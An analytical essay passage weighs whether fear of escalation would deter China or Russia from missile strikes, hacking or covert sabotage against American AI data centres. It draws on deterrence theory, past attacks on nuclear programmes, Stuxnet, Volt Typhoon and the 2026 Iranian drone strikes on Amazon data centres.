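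A nuclear version of the pledge would be hard to believe. By Correll's count, China has more than 600 deliverable warheads, and it could answer an American nuclear strike by destroying American cities. The president would be risking millions of lives over computers that were already broken. Colby himself has acknowledged this problem in more general terms. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), he said in August that using strategic nuclear weapons could cause a catastrophe far out of proportion to the dispute. He thought it more plausible that political leaders would refuse to use them.

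Deterrence theorists reply that a government can deter an attack without being willing to start a nuclear war on purpose, so long as its response might set off events that neither side fully controls. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Mueller argues that nuclear weapons are so destructive that leaders take even a small chance of their use seriously. In the earlier example, where domination was a loss of 100, a missile strike had an expected gain of 30 for the attacker. If China's leaders rated a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, a 3% chance of one would cancel that gain.

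But Mueller also thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. If he is right, most of the risk of nuclear war would come from decisions that leaders could choose not to make. The United States might bomb Chinese bases, and China might then attack American ones, but at each step both governments would have a strong reason to stop.

A threat of conventional retaliation is easier to believe, and the United States already pays for armed forces meant to be able to fight China. Mueller notes that a government is sometimes not tempted to break its word, because retaliating is in its own interest once it has been attacked. This could well be true of a strike on Chinese data centres, since the United States would want to stop China from taking the lead after losing its own computing. But a trailing rival might be willing to attack even if it expected to lose its own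 data centres in return.

Governments can make their threats more believable by making it harder for themselves to back down. Mueller mentions making public commitments that would be politically damaging to abandon, and placing valuable sites near civilian populations so that an attack on the sites is more likely to escalate. The second method is the opposite of the Center for AI Safety's advice to build far from cities. A missile strike on a remote desert compound would kill few bystanders, and so would give a president less reason to retaliate. An advocate who relied only on fear of escalation would have to favour putting data centres where an attack would kill more Americans, a policy it is hard to imagine any government defending in public.

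An exact pledge also has drawbacks. If Washington promised to retaliate for any missile strike, China might conclude that it could safely use anything short of a missile. Leaders also dislike rigid commitments, and Mueller says that American and Russian leaders have failed to carry out many of their threats in the past decade.

A pledge could increase the overall danger even if China believed it. Suppose that without a pledge there is a 20% chance of a missile strike, and a 5% chance that a strike would lead to nuclear war. The overall chance of nuclear war is then 1%. If the pledge halved the chance of a strike but raised the chance of escalation after one to 20%, the overall chance would be 2%. These numbers are invented, but anyone proposing a pledge needs to show that the lower chance of a strike would outweigh the higher chance of escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum,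 2025) includes preventive war among five ways in which racing could lead to a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Fear of escalation can make such a war less likely, but only because both countries remain exposed to escalation.

### Who has more at stake?

When neither side can win a nuclear war, a crisis tends to favour the government that is willing to run the greater risk. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked out a simple measure of this in lectures he gave in 1959. A government's critical risk is the highest chance of war that it will accept rather than back down. In simplified form,

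critical risk = L / W

where L is what it would lose by backing down and W is what it would lose in a war.

W is 150 for both countries, as in the earlier example. If China is certain that backing down means domination, a loss (L) of 100, it will accept up to a 67% chance of war. If the United States would give up only a lead in AI, worth perhaps 30, it will accept up to 20%. China then has far more resolve. But if China thinks there is only a 50% chance that backing down means domination, its L falls to 50 and its critical risk to 33%.

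A missile strike would also give the United States more to lose by backing down. Besides slowing its work on AI, it would be letting a foreign government bomb American territory and get its way. If that raised the American loss from 30 to 75, the United States would accept a 50% chance of war, which is more than China would accept if it were uncertain but less than it would accept if it were certain.

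Colby (2026), in *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, warned officers that the United States could not assume its resolve would be greater, especially in wars far from America and close to an adversary's territory, where the adversary may see its prestige, security and political survival at stake. An attack on data centres in Texas or Virginia would instead hit American soil, which should make an American response more likely. But if China's leaders feared for China's political survival, the location of the attack would not remove that fear. The escalation argument is therefore weaker against a government convinced it will soon lose its sovereignty than against one that is only worried about American AI.

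### The gap between a limited strike and a nuclear reply

Nuclear deterrence can make smaller attacks safer. If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, each may believe that it can use limited force without provoking one. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox and usually trace it to the political scientist Glenn Snyder in the 1960s. India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought a limited war in 1999, and in May 2025 they fired missiles at each other's territory for several days without using nuclear weapons. Delaney is right that nuclear rivals avoid major wars, but China would not need to fight one to destroy a few data centres.

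The growth of China's arsenal could widen the gap. Kadlec said it had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and was on course to pass 1,000 by 2030. He described its purpose as a "strategic shield" behind which Chinese forces could attack their neighbours, particularly Taiwan. It might also protect China from retaliation after a limited strike on American data centres. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a nuclear state can resist coercion, if the issue is important enough, by raising the risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. China could do this if the United States threatened to punish it for a strike.

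Some American nuclear strategists would close the gap through superiority. They argue that an enemy would not dare to start at a lower level of violence if the United States could win at every higher one. Colby seems to have given up on this. He said in August that neither country could "absolutely dominate" because both have nuclear weapons. In his review, he is instead looking for limited nuclear options that a president might be willing to use, which could make a nuclear reply to a conventional strike more believable. But in testimony published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026), Colby said the added options were for deterring or responding to "a nuclear contingency". He and Correll also gave little indication of whether the new weapons might be the first used in a conflict. Their plans are therefore hard to read as a promise to defend data centres with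 nuclear weapons.

The prospect of conventional retaliation makes the gap much narrower. Even if the Chinese government were sure that America would not use nuclear weapons, it would still have to expect attacks on its bases, ships or power stations. It could gain from a limited strike only if it thought it could bear those losses, or that Washington would choose a milder response. The reader of Delaney's survey thought a milder response quite likely. Americans who wanted to escalate would have to win the argument against people who preferred more hacking of Chinese projects, which would be more discreet and less likely to anger other countries.

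### Can an ambiguous threat deter?

MAIM's critics often object that China could not say exactly which American advance would lead it to attack. Delaney reports the reply that a threat can deter without being exact. It is unclear what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never fire. Similarly, the United States might hold back from an all-out race because it did not know at what point China would attack.

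This is a good answer to the complaint about red lines, but it applies equally to both sides. China would also be unsure what the United States would do after a missile strike. If a vague Chinese threat can restrain the United States, a vague American threat can restrain China, and current US nuclear policy already includes one. The comparison with NATO also suggests that the effect may be limited. Uncertainty discourages the boldest Russian flights, but Russian aircraft still come close often enough that governments have to discuss when to shoot. A rival deterred by uncertainty would probably avoid missiles and look for something smaller.

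### Would Russia be readier to strike than China?

Delaney remarks in passing that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI. China can hope to catch up, and it has a large AI industry that American retaliation could destroy. Russia has no such hope and little AI industry to lose, so a threat to retaliate in kind would do little to deter it. The United States would have to threaten something else that Moscow valued.

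Russia is also better able to discourage retaliation. Correll put its arsenal at about 4,600 warheads, up to 2,000 of them for use in a regional war. He said Russia's doctrine allows nuclear use to manage threats it considers existential, including conventional ones, and that it had used nuclear threats to coerce its opponents over Ukraine. If Moscow believed that American AI threatened the survival of the Russian state, Washington would have to take its nuclear threats seriously.

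Russia's nuclear arsenal also gives it less reason to fear American superintelligence. If Fearon is right that AI will not cancel nuclear deterrence, Russia would remain dangerous to invade however large America's lead. Russia would put that security at risk by physically attacking the United States. The United States might also be unable to tell whether an incoming missile was nuclear, because Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile has a nuclear version, the Kh-102. Russia may well be more willing than China to try sabotage, but the case that it is more willing to fire missiles at America is weak. The possibility of a Russian attack still matters to dominance advocates, because an understanding with Beijing would not remove it.

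### How the argument fares at each level of physical attack

Fear of escalation bears differently on each of the physical attacks in Delaney's list.

| Attack | How far fear of escalation should restrain a rival |
|---|---|
| Hired criminals cut cables, damage power connections or blow up a building | Little, while the rival expects to stay hidden |
| Repeated killings of leading AI researchers | More, since each death adds to the chance of exposure and to public anger |
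| A few missiles or drones against one site | Strongly, mainly through fear of conventional retaliation |
| A missile campaign against many data centres and power stations | Very strongly, because American policy would permit a nuclear reply |
| Nuclear strikes on AI sites | Almost completely, short of a belief that the state is about to fall |
| Nuclear explosions high above the United States | Almost completely, for the same reason |

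High-altitude nuclear explosions are the most effective attack on the list and one of the least likely. Their electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics over a huge area. Delaney thinks that a few explosions might set AI development back by years, and that the United States could probably not intercept all the missiles. But the attack would also cut off electricity to hospitals and water supplies, and China would have broken its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. An American president would therefore hesitate far less to respond with nuclear weapons than after an attack that only damaged computers. A desperate government might still convince itself that the attack was limited, since the blast would kill nobody on the ground.

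War would change most of these judgements. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, either country might attack the other's AI industry to pressure it or to weaken its economy and armed forces. The attacker would already have accepted much of the risk that holds it back in peacetime, so firing missiles at data centres would add less risk than it would in peacetime.

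## What does the record of attacks on weapons programmes and data centres show?

Governments have attacked one another's nuclear programmes since 1942, when British commandos set out to attack a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. Nobody has bombed a data centre to stop superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from these older cases. Hendrycks and Khoja cite Iran, while those who doubt that rivals would dare to strike can point to the nuclear programmes that nobody attacked.

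In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen times since 1941 when a state targeted nuclear sites in a country without nuclear weapons. Only a handful of these happened outside an ongoing war.

### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was fighting Iran and did not hit back. Libya hoped to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona in revenge, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping.

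Historians still disagree about how long Israel's destruction of the Osiraq reactor delayed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and the raid may have sped the programme up. Iraq seems to have wanted the reactor mainly to give its scientists know-how, rather than to make plutonium for bombs. After the raid, Saddam Hussein backed a much more determined effort to build nuclear weapons, and Iraq was close to succeeding when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991.

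The raid on Syria in September 2007 had a cleaner result. Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help, before it began operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins, did not retaliate and never rebuilt the reactor. Few foreign leaders complained. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the US Air Force could easily have destroyed the reactor, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification "would create severe blowback".

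Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had a single critical site and that neither was on the verge of a bomb. Attackers had a harder time where those conditions were missing. The Allies had to attack the Norwegian plant several times, and the hundreds of bombs they dropped in a November 1943 raid set production back by only a few months. In 1991 American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear sites, partly because the United States did not know they existed. An American superintelligence project would be as easy a target as Osiraq only if most of it were in one place and China knew where.

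### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant at Natanz, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated that the nuclear programme had been delayed by a few months. In July the Pentagon's spokesman said the delay was one to two years. International inspectors could no longer check what had become of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

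Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel over twelve days. Its attack on the United States was much milder. It gave warning before firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and they killed nobody. A ceasefire followed the next day.

The peace lasted about eight months, until the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in late February 2026. The campaign went well beyond nuclear sites, so its effect on the nuclear programme is hard to separate from the general destruction. This time Iran hit targets in the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. Years earlier, Fuhrmann had named the closing of the strait as a risk that American officials would have to weigh before bombing Iran, but it did not stop them.

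The Iranian case is useful evidence for supporters of MAIM. Two governments bombed a programme they feared, and bombed the same country again within a year, although some retaliation was foreseeable. But Iran could not destroy American cities, and its mild response in 2025 suggests that Iran, rather than its attackers, feared escalation. A dominance advocate can therefore accept this evidence and still doubt that China would attack the United States in the same way.

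### Why the United States left China's nuclear sites alone

In the early 1960s the United States feared that China would build a nuclear bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the American debate over whether to stop it in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), using declassified papers. President Kennedy's arms control director recalled him musing that "an anonymous airplane" might destroy China's few nuclear facilities. Kennedy's officials sounded out Moscow about joint action in 1963, and President Johnson approved a second approach to Moscow in 1964. The Soviets turned both down.

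In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished a secret study of the options. He considered four:

- American bombers could attack openly, but would need a great many flights to destroy the sites.
- Taiwan's air force could attack, but it was too weak to do so alone and Washington could not convincingly hide its help.
- Agents inside China could sabotage the plants, but the United States had no such agents.
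- Taiwan could parachute in a team of a hundred saboteurs, who might do great damage without destroying a site completely.

He thought any of these would set China back perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences. American intelligence might not have found all the targets. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia, and foreign governments would condemn an unprovoked attack. He also expected a nuclear-armed China to behave cautiously, so he did not think the threat justified "great political costs or high military risks".

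President Johnson did not attack. He wanted to avoid a war with China while the fighting in Vietnam was growing, and he faced an election in November. Burr and Richelson could not establish whether he ever read the full study, though he received a short summary of its conclusions. They also think no one can know what Kennedy would have done. Kennedy had called the danger intolerable before his officials had seriously analysed it.

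The Americans also misunderstood the programme they were thinking of bombing. The CIA assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and in August 1964 it predicted no test before the end of the year. On 16 October China tested a bomb made with enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that Robert Johnson had thought China might never be able to finish. A raid on Baotou, where the CIA believed it had found a plutonium reactor, could have left the Lanzhou plant untouched. China could similarly misjudge which American laboratory was closest to superintelligence.

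Fear of retaliation was one of several reasons the United States did not attack China's nuclear programme, and the retaliation it feared was conventional, since China had no nuclear weapons yet. The belief that the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb mattered at least as much. If Chinese leaders came to believe they could tolerate American AI, they would probably hold back too. The case is less reassuring if they expect their country to lose its independence.

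### Why the Soviet Union held back in 1969

Five years later, China had a few nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was now talking about destroying them. This is the closest case in the record to a preventive attack on a nuclear power's most important weapons programme.

The crisis began on 2 March 1969, when about 300 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. According to a 2010 history by CNA, an American defence research organisation, the Soviets moved bombers to Siberia and Mongolia in June, and the crews practised strikes on Chinese nuclear sites there. It also reports that on 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official what the United States would do if the Soviets destroyed China's nuclear sites. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) identifies Davydov as a KGB officer and leaves open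 whether he was testing American reactions to a real plan or trying to frighten Beijing.

China's arsenal was a poor deterrent. The CIA estimated it at fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, all vulnerable to a first strike. Mao had said the previous November that "in a sense" China was still a non-nuclear power. Beijing relied instead on the threat of a long ground war. Premier Zhou Enlai told his Soviet counterpart in September that if Moscow bombed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and fight to the end.

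That threat seems to have worried Moscow. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet official who later defected, said the leadership was terrified of an invasion by millions of Chinese. By his account, the defence minister wanted to use nuclear weapons without restriction, while another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned that a massive nuclear attack would mean world war and that even a limited one would leave China fighting on. The CIA thought a conventional air strike was Moscow's most attractive military option, but it also thought that China might start a protracted war in response and that the Soviets could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon that could reach them. In the documents Burr collected, State Department specialists added that an attack could not remove the Chinese threat for good.

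Nobody has shown that Moscow came close to attacking, although Fuhrmann lists 1969 among the cases in which a government seriously considered an attack. CNA found no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear strike, and some evidence that they gave more thought to a conventional one. It concluded that their threats were mostly meant to force China to negotiate. If so, it is hard to credit China's threat of a long war with preventing an attack.

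The Soviet threats pushed China into border talks, which opened on 20 October, but they did not stop its nuclear programme. China tested two nuclear devices in late September, at the height of the scare. MAIM's supporters might still see the episode as a preventive threat that led to bargaining without an attack. But the threats also made the crisis more dangerous. Chinese leaders convinced themselves that the Soviet delegation's aircraft might be carrying nuclear weapons, left Beijing, and on 18 October put their nuclear missiles on alert for the only time in China's history.

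### Do expected costs deter preventive attacks?

For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected data on every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They then tested which circumstances made attacking or considering an attack more likely.

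Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme if they had fought the country building the bomb before, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two had sharply different foreign policy interests. Fear of military retaliation did not deter attacks, and apparently neither did fear of international condemnation. They concluded that states will accept serious consequences if they think another country's bomb would be a major threat to them.

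This is the best statistical evidence against the claim that fear of escalation would protect American data centres. Fox and colleagues reproduced part of it in 2020. Using the original data and code, they got the same estimate for prior violent conflict as Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. A positive number means that past fighting makes an attack more likely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is clearly positive but its size is uncertain.

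The finding has an important weakness here because it treats considering an attack and carrying one out as the same kind of outcome. The United States seriously considered bombing China's programme but decided against it, partly because of the likely consequences. An analysis that groups this case with the destruction of Osiraq can show that expected retaliation does not stop governments from planning attacks, but it is much weaker evidence about whether expected retaliation stops them from carrying those plans out. Fuhrmann's own survey gives several examples of governments holding back because of the consequences they expected. He thought that fear of the military consequences helped to keep the United States from bombing North Korea in 1994, and that India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it expected the world to condemn it.

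The data also leave out targets that already had nuclear weapons. The attackers who were not deterred therefore risked only conventional retaliation, usually from a weaker country.

Two of the three circumstances apply to both the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea and have widely differing interests. The third applies only to China, which is an autocracy. Every strike Fuhrmann counted on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy. This pattern suggests that an American attack on Chinese AI is more likely than a Chinese attack on American AI. But the pattern may not hold for the AI race, because it rests on the idea that foreign governments find democracies more predictable and less threatening, and Chinese leaders may not see the United States that way.

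### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, in the first days of Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm. Two in the United Arab Emirates took direct hits, and a drone that landed nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that this was believed to be the first deliberate air attack on data centres.

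The drones damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to put out fires did more damage. Amazon divides its Emirati operation into three separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The attack knocked out two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain*. Several large Emirati banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruption. Amazon said late on 3 March that repairs in the Emirates were progressing, but it expected a prolonged recovery and had told customers to move their work to other regions. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) notes that the outages stayed local, unlike some earlier AWS failures caused by software.

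The Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to establish the role of such centres in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". It was the only site attacked that the drones did not hit directly. The American armed forces use AWS, and several news organisations reported that the forces had used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on it, to help assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran. It is not known whether the drones disrupted any of this work. A contractor for the US Air Force said that the more sensitive government data stayed in facilities inside the United States, though some contractors' data might have been affected.

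The United States was already bombing Iran, so its later behaviour is not evidence of how it would have responded to an attack on data centres alone. On 9 March President Trump said that the war would end very soon. Analysts expected other countries to attack data centres too. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the data-centre strikes "a harbinger of what's to come" and did not expect such attacks to stay in the Middle East. Others began to discuss missile defences for data centres.

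The strikes weaken Wildeford and Delaney's point that governments treat data centres as off limits. A few drones were enough to disable most of an Amazon regional network. Amazon's customers could move their work elsewhere, but an AI developer that lost a site holding most of its chips might find no comparable site.

However, the attack is a weak test of deterrence. The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, so it had far less to lose by provoking the United States than China would in peacetime. Iran was also trying to hurt a wartime enemy, and had no apparent interest in slowing the development of superintelligence.

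### How closely do the precedents fit?

A Chinese missile strike on an American AI project would combine features that have never occurred together.

| Case | Nuclear weapons on the target's side | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's raids on Iraq (1981) and Syria (2007) | None | No active fighting between the two sides |
| American strikes on Iran (2025) | None | Israel and Iran already at war |
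| Soviet threats against China (1969) | A few, easily destroyed | Border clashes, but no strike on nuclear sites |
| Iraqi missiles fired at Dimona (1991) | An Israeli arsenal | Gulf War |
| Iranian drones at Amazon's data centres (2026) | An American arsenal, though the host countries had none | Open war, outside American territory |
| Chinese missiles at American data centres (hypothetical) | Thousands of warheads | Peacetime, on American soil |

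Iraq's attack on Dimona is the case hardest to reconcile with the escalation argument. In 1991 Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, fired missiles at the main nuclear site of Israel, which did. The missiles came nowhere near the reactor, and Israel did not retaliate. Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian airfields likewise brought no nuclear reply. A nuclear arsenal evidently does not prevent every conventional attack on its owner. However, both Iraq and Ukraine were already at war and under bombardment when they attacked.

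Outside such wars, Fuhrmann found three occasions on which someone proposed or planned an attack on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state. Some Americans wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviets considered attacking China in 1969, and Libya hoped to hit Dimona in 1981. None of the attacks took place, as one would expect if nuclear weapons deter them. But there are only three cases. Even if an attack had been 50% likely in each, there would have been a one in eight chance of seeing none. If it had been 30% likely in each, that chance would have been about one in three. The cases also differ too much to count as three trials of the same thing, since Libya could not have carried out its plan without help.

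The record strongly supports one part of the preventive-sabotage objection, that governments use force against programmes they fear, sometimes years before the danger arrives and sometimes more than once. Delaney's 60% for Chinese sabotage, which includes hacking, does not look too high given that history. But the record is too weak to give a probability that China would fire missiles at the United States in peacetime. A dominance advocate who says it never would and a supporter of MAIM who says it surely would are both going beyond the evidence.

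Robert Johnson rejected an attack that might have delayed China's bomb by four or five years, because he expected China to get one eventually. But in a close race to superintelligence, a six-month delay might change who finishes first, so a rival might accept risks that would have seemed foolish in the nuclear cases.

The list of cases is also skewed towards attacks that were impossible to hide. A bombed reactor is obvious, but the victim of successful sabotage may blame its own engineers. The world learned of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, only after it had spread to machines outside its target. Other operations may have stayed secret, so the known cases probably understate how often governments interfere with programmes they fear.

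## Does the escalation reply hold for hacking and covert sabotage?

Governments break into one another's computer networks constantly, and no intrusion has yet started a war. Fear of escalation therefore gives China much less reason to avoid hacking an American AI project than to avoid bombing one. A dominance advocate can answer that serious sabotage would risk escalation in a way that ordinary spying does not, or that the project could survive it and still finish first.

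### Why governments put up with hacking

In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, Borghard and Lonergan (2019) gave four reasons why cyberattacks have not escalated. A government that wants to hit back may have no way into the right network when it needs one. Even if it has access, the effects of an attack are hard to predict and usually small. Using the access also reveals it, so commanders may prefer to save it. Finally, hacking seldom does enough harm for governments to answer it with military force.

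These limits, which make hacking safe, also make it an unreliable way to sabotage a project. If China has no way into an American lab at the critical moment, or can't predict what an attack will do, it can't count on stopping the project.

Erica Lonergan (formerly Borghard) and Shawn Lonergan add in their later book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, that deniability makes it easier for both sides to avoid escalation. A victim that cannot prove who attacked it, or does not want to name the attacker in public, has an excuse for doing little.

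The choice of weapon seems to matter even when the damage is the same. In a 2019 survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described attacks on the United States to Americans and varied the means of attack. People were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack, even when they thought it did about as much damage as other attacks. Kreps and Schneider called this kind of barrier to escalation a firebreak.

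The firebreak between cyberattacks and military force is weaker when a cyberattack kills people. Kreps and Das found in *Warring from the virtual to the real* that support for air strikes rose sharply if a cyberattack killed Americans rather than only costing them money. Agreement between Republicans and Democrats on who was responsible had a smaller effect, but it raised support for a wider range of responses. Sabotage of a training run would kill nobody, and the culprit might stay in doubt for months, so an American president would find it hard to win public support for bombing China over it.

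The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, described a war game in which the players representing Beijing mostly preferred to gather intelligence and lobby other governments rather than launch escalatory cyberattacks. In a survey of 800 people recruited online, about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose mild diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose an escalatory offensive response. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen found a similar pattern in data on real cyber operations between 2000 and 2016. In their Cato Institute paper, *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), they concluded that attacks neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them.

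None of this research concerned superintelligence. Some of it studied members of the public rather than presidents, and the attacks in Valeriano and Jensen's data rarely aimed at a decisive result. Victims may have stayed calm because little was at stake. A government that believed a foreign saboteur had deprived it of a lasting lead in AI might respond less calmly.

### When hacking could still lead to war

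Whether hacking leads to escalation may depend as much on its timing as on the damage it does. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that hacking can relieve pressure in quiet times, because it lets rivals hurt each other without resorting to more dangerous means. When war seems near, hacking can instead add to the pressure, because each government may want to use its access before losing it and may read the other's intrusions as preparation for an attack. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* likewise warns American officials not to expect too much of hacking as a way to calm a military crisis.

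Hacking of nuclear command systems is the clearest danger, and Lonergan and Lonergan treat it as an exception to their generally reassuring account. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players manage a crisis between nuclear powers. They varied whether a team had a secret means of hacking the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not push players into using nuclear weapons first. Teams with a cyber weapon they trusted were more worrying, because they planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Some vulnerable teams delegated launch decisions in advance or automated them, which makes an accident more likely.

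An attack on the power grid that supplies an AI lab could also black out hospitals and military bases, even though the lab itself is not part of the nuclear command system. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and that no rival seems eager to test how destructive an attack would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja meant this as a defence of vague red lines, but it also helps the dominance advocate, since it suggests that China would hesitate to use the most damaging kinds of hacking. Fear of escalation protects a project far less against sabotage that affects only the project.

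### Stuxnet and the delay it caused

Stuxnet is the best-known case of such narrow sabotage. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so the Iranians had reason to blame faulty equipment. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Journalists traced it to a joint American and Israeli operation, which neither government has officially acknowledged.

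Estimates of the delay vary widely. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the Obama administration's internal estimate was 18 months to two years. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, thought the worm might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at the plant. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown over the period, and that the worm may have helped Iran by exposing its weaknesses.

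If the official estimate was right, a computer worm delayed Iran about as long as the Pentagon later said the 2025 bombing had, with far less risk of war. Iran's president played down the damage, and Iran did not respond with military force, though American officials blamed it for later attacks that disrupted American banks' websites and wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. If Barzashka was right, the operation was safe but achieved little.

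*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, cites the cyberattacks on Iran's programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's as precedents for sabotaging AI. The comparison is limited because Iran was under sanctions and had trouble replacing specialised machines, whereas an American lab could restore software from a copy. Sabotage that damaged chips or power equipment would be a closer parallel, because replacements can take months to arrive.

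### Volt Typhoon

Stuxnet was a government's sabotage of a weaker country, but there is also evidence that China has prepared to sabotage the United States. In May 2023 Microsoft exposed a group of Chinese state hackers that it called Volt Typhoon. American security agencies said in February 2024 that the group had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Many of the targets had little value for spying. The agencies concluded that China was positioning itself to disrupt American infrastructure in a major crisis or war.

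China publicly denied any part in this. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission and a warning.

The United States responded with public warnings and a court-approved operation to remove the hackers' software from hundreds of infected routers. It did not treat the intrusions as an armed attack, although secret Chinese preparations to bomb the same power stations would surely have caused a crisis. China could reasonably conclude that it can enter the systems that data centres depend on and face only mild consequences if the Americans find out.

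However, no one has shown that Volt Typhoon used its access to cause a major disruption. China may have held back because it feared the response, and it may also have been saving the access for a war over Taiwan. An article in War on the Rocks points out that cyber capabilities often lose their value once the other side knows about them, because it can then fix the weakness. If China used its access to an American power company to slow an AI lab, it might lose access that it wanted for an invasion. It would probably make that trade only if it thought American AI was the greater danger.

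### Could an AI project survive covert sabotage?

Advocates who accept that China will hack can still argue that hacking will not do enough harm. Abecassis makes this argument by pointing to saved copies, and Wildeford and Delaney make it by saying that training can move elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, add that even well-resourced states seem to struggle to severely damage a chosen target by hacking. Countries with strong cyber forces have carried out few very damaging attacks, even when at war.

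Restoring a saved copy works well only if the lab knows when the tampering began. Suppose a lab saves its model every day and discovers on day 60 that an intruder has been interfering since day 40. It loses 20 days of training, plus the time needed to find and fix the security hole. If the lab cannot date the intrusion, or if the intruder altered the training data before the run started, there may be no safe copy and the lab might have to start over.

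Whether such a loss matters depends on the length of the lead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones in hacking skill. It put the lag at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and found a smaller gap in tests covering models up to February 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag is a guide to the overall American lead, but only a rough one. AISI also warned that open models might not match closed models' more recent jumps. But if the American lead is about six months, a delay that long would erase it. A delay just before an intelligence recursion could be worse, because it might let China automate its research first.

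China would probably need many successful operations to cause that much delay, and the risk of war could add up even if each operation were fairly safe. Suppose that each has a 50% chance of delaying the Americans by a month and a 2% chance of starting a war. Twelve operations would cause an average delay of six months, and the chance that at least one led to war would be a little over 20%, not far below the 30% assumed earlier for a missile strike. These numbers are invented, and the risks may not be independent, since a victim that tolerates three attacks may tolerate a fourth.

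Barnett and Scher worry that a sabotage campaign could also run out of usable methods, since each attack uses up a weakness and the target strengthens its defences. The threat of sabotage would then no longer restrain anyone. An advocate of dominance would welcome this, except that it might push China towards missiles.

### The doubt that sabotage leaves behind

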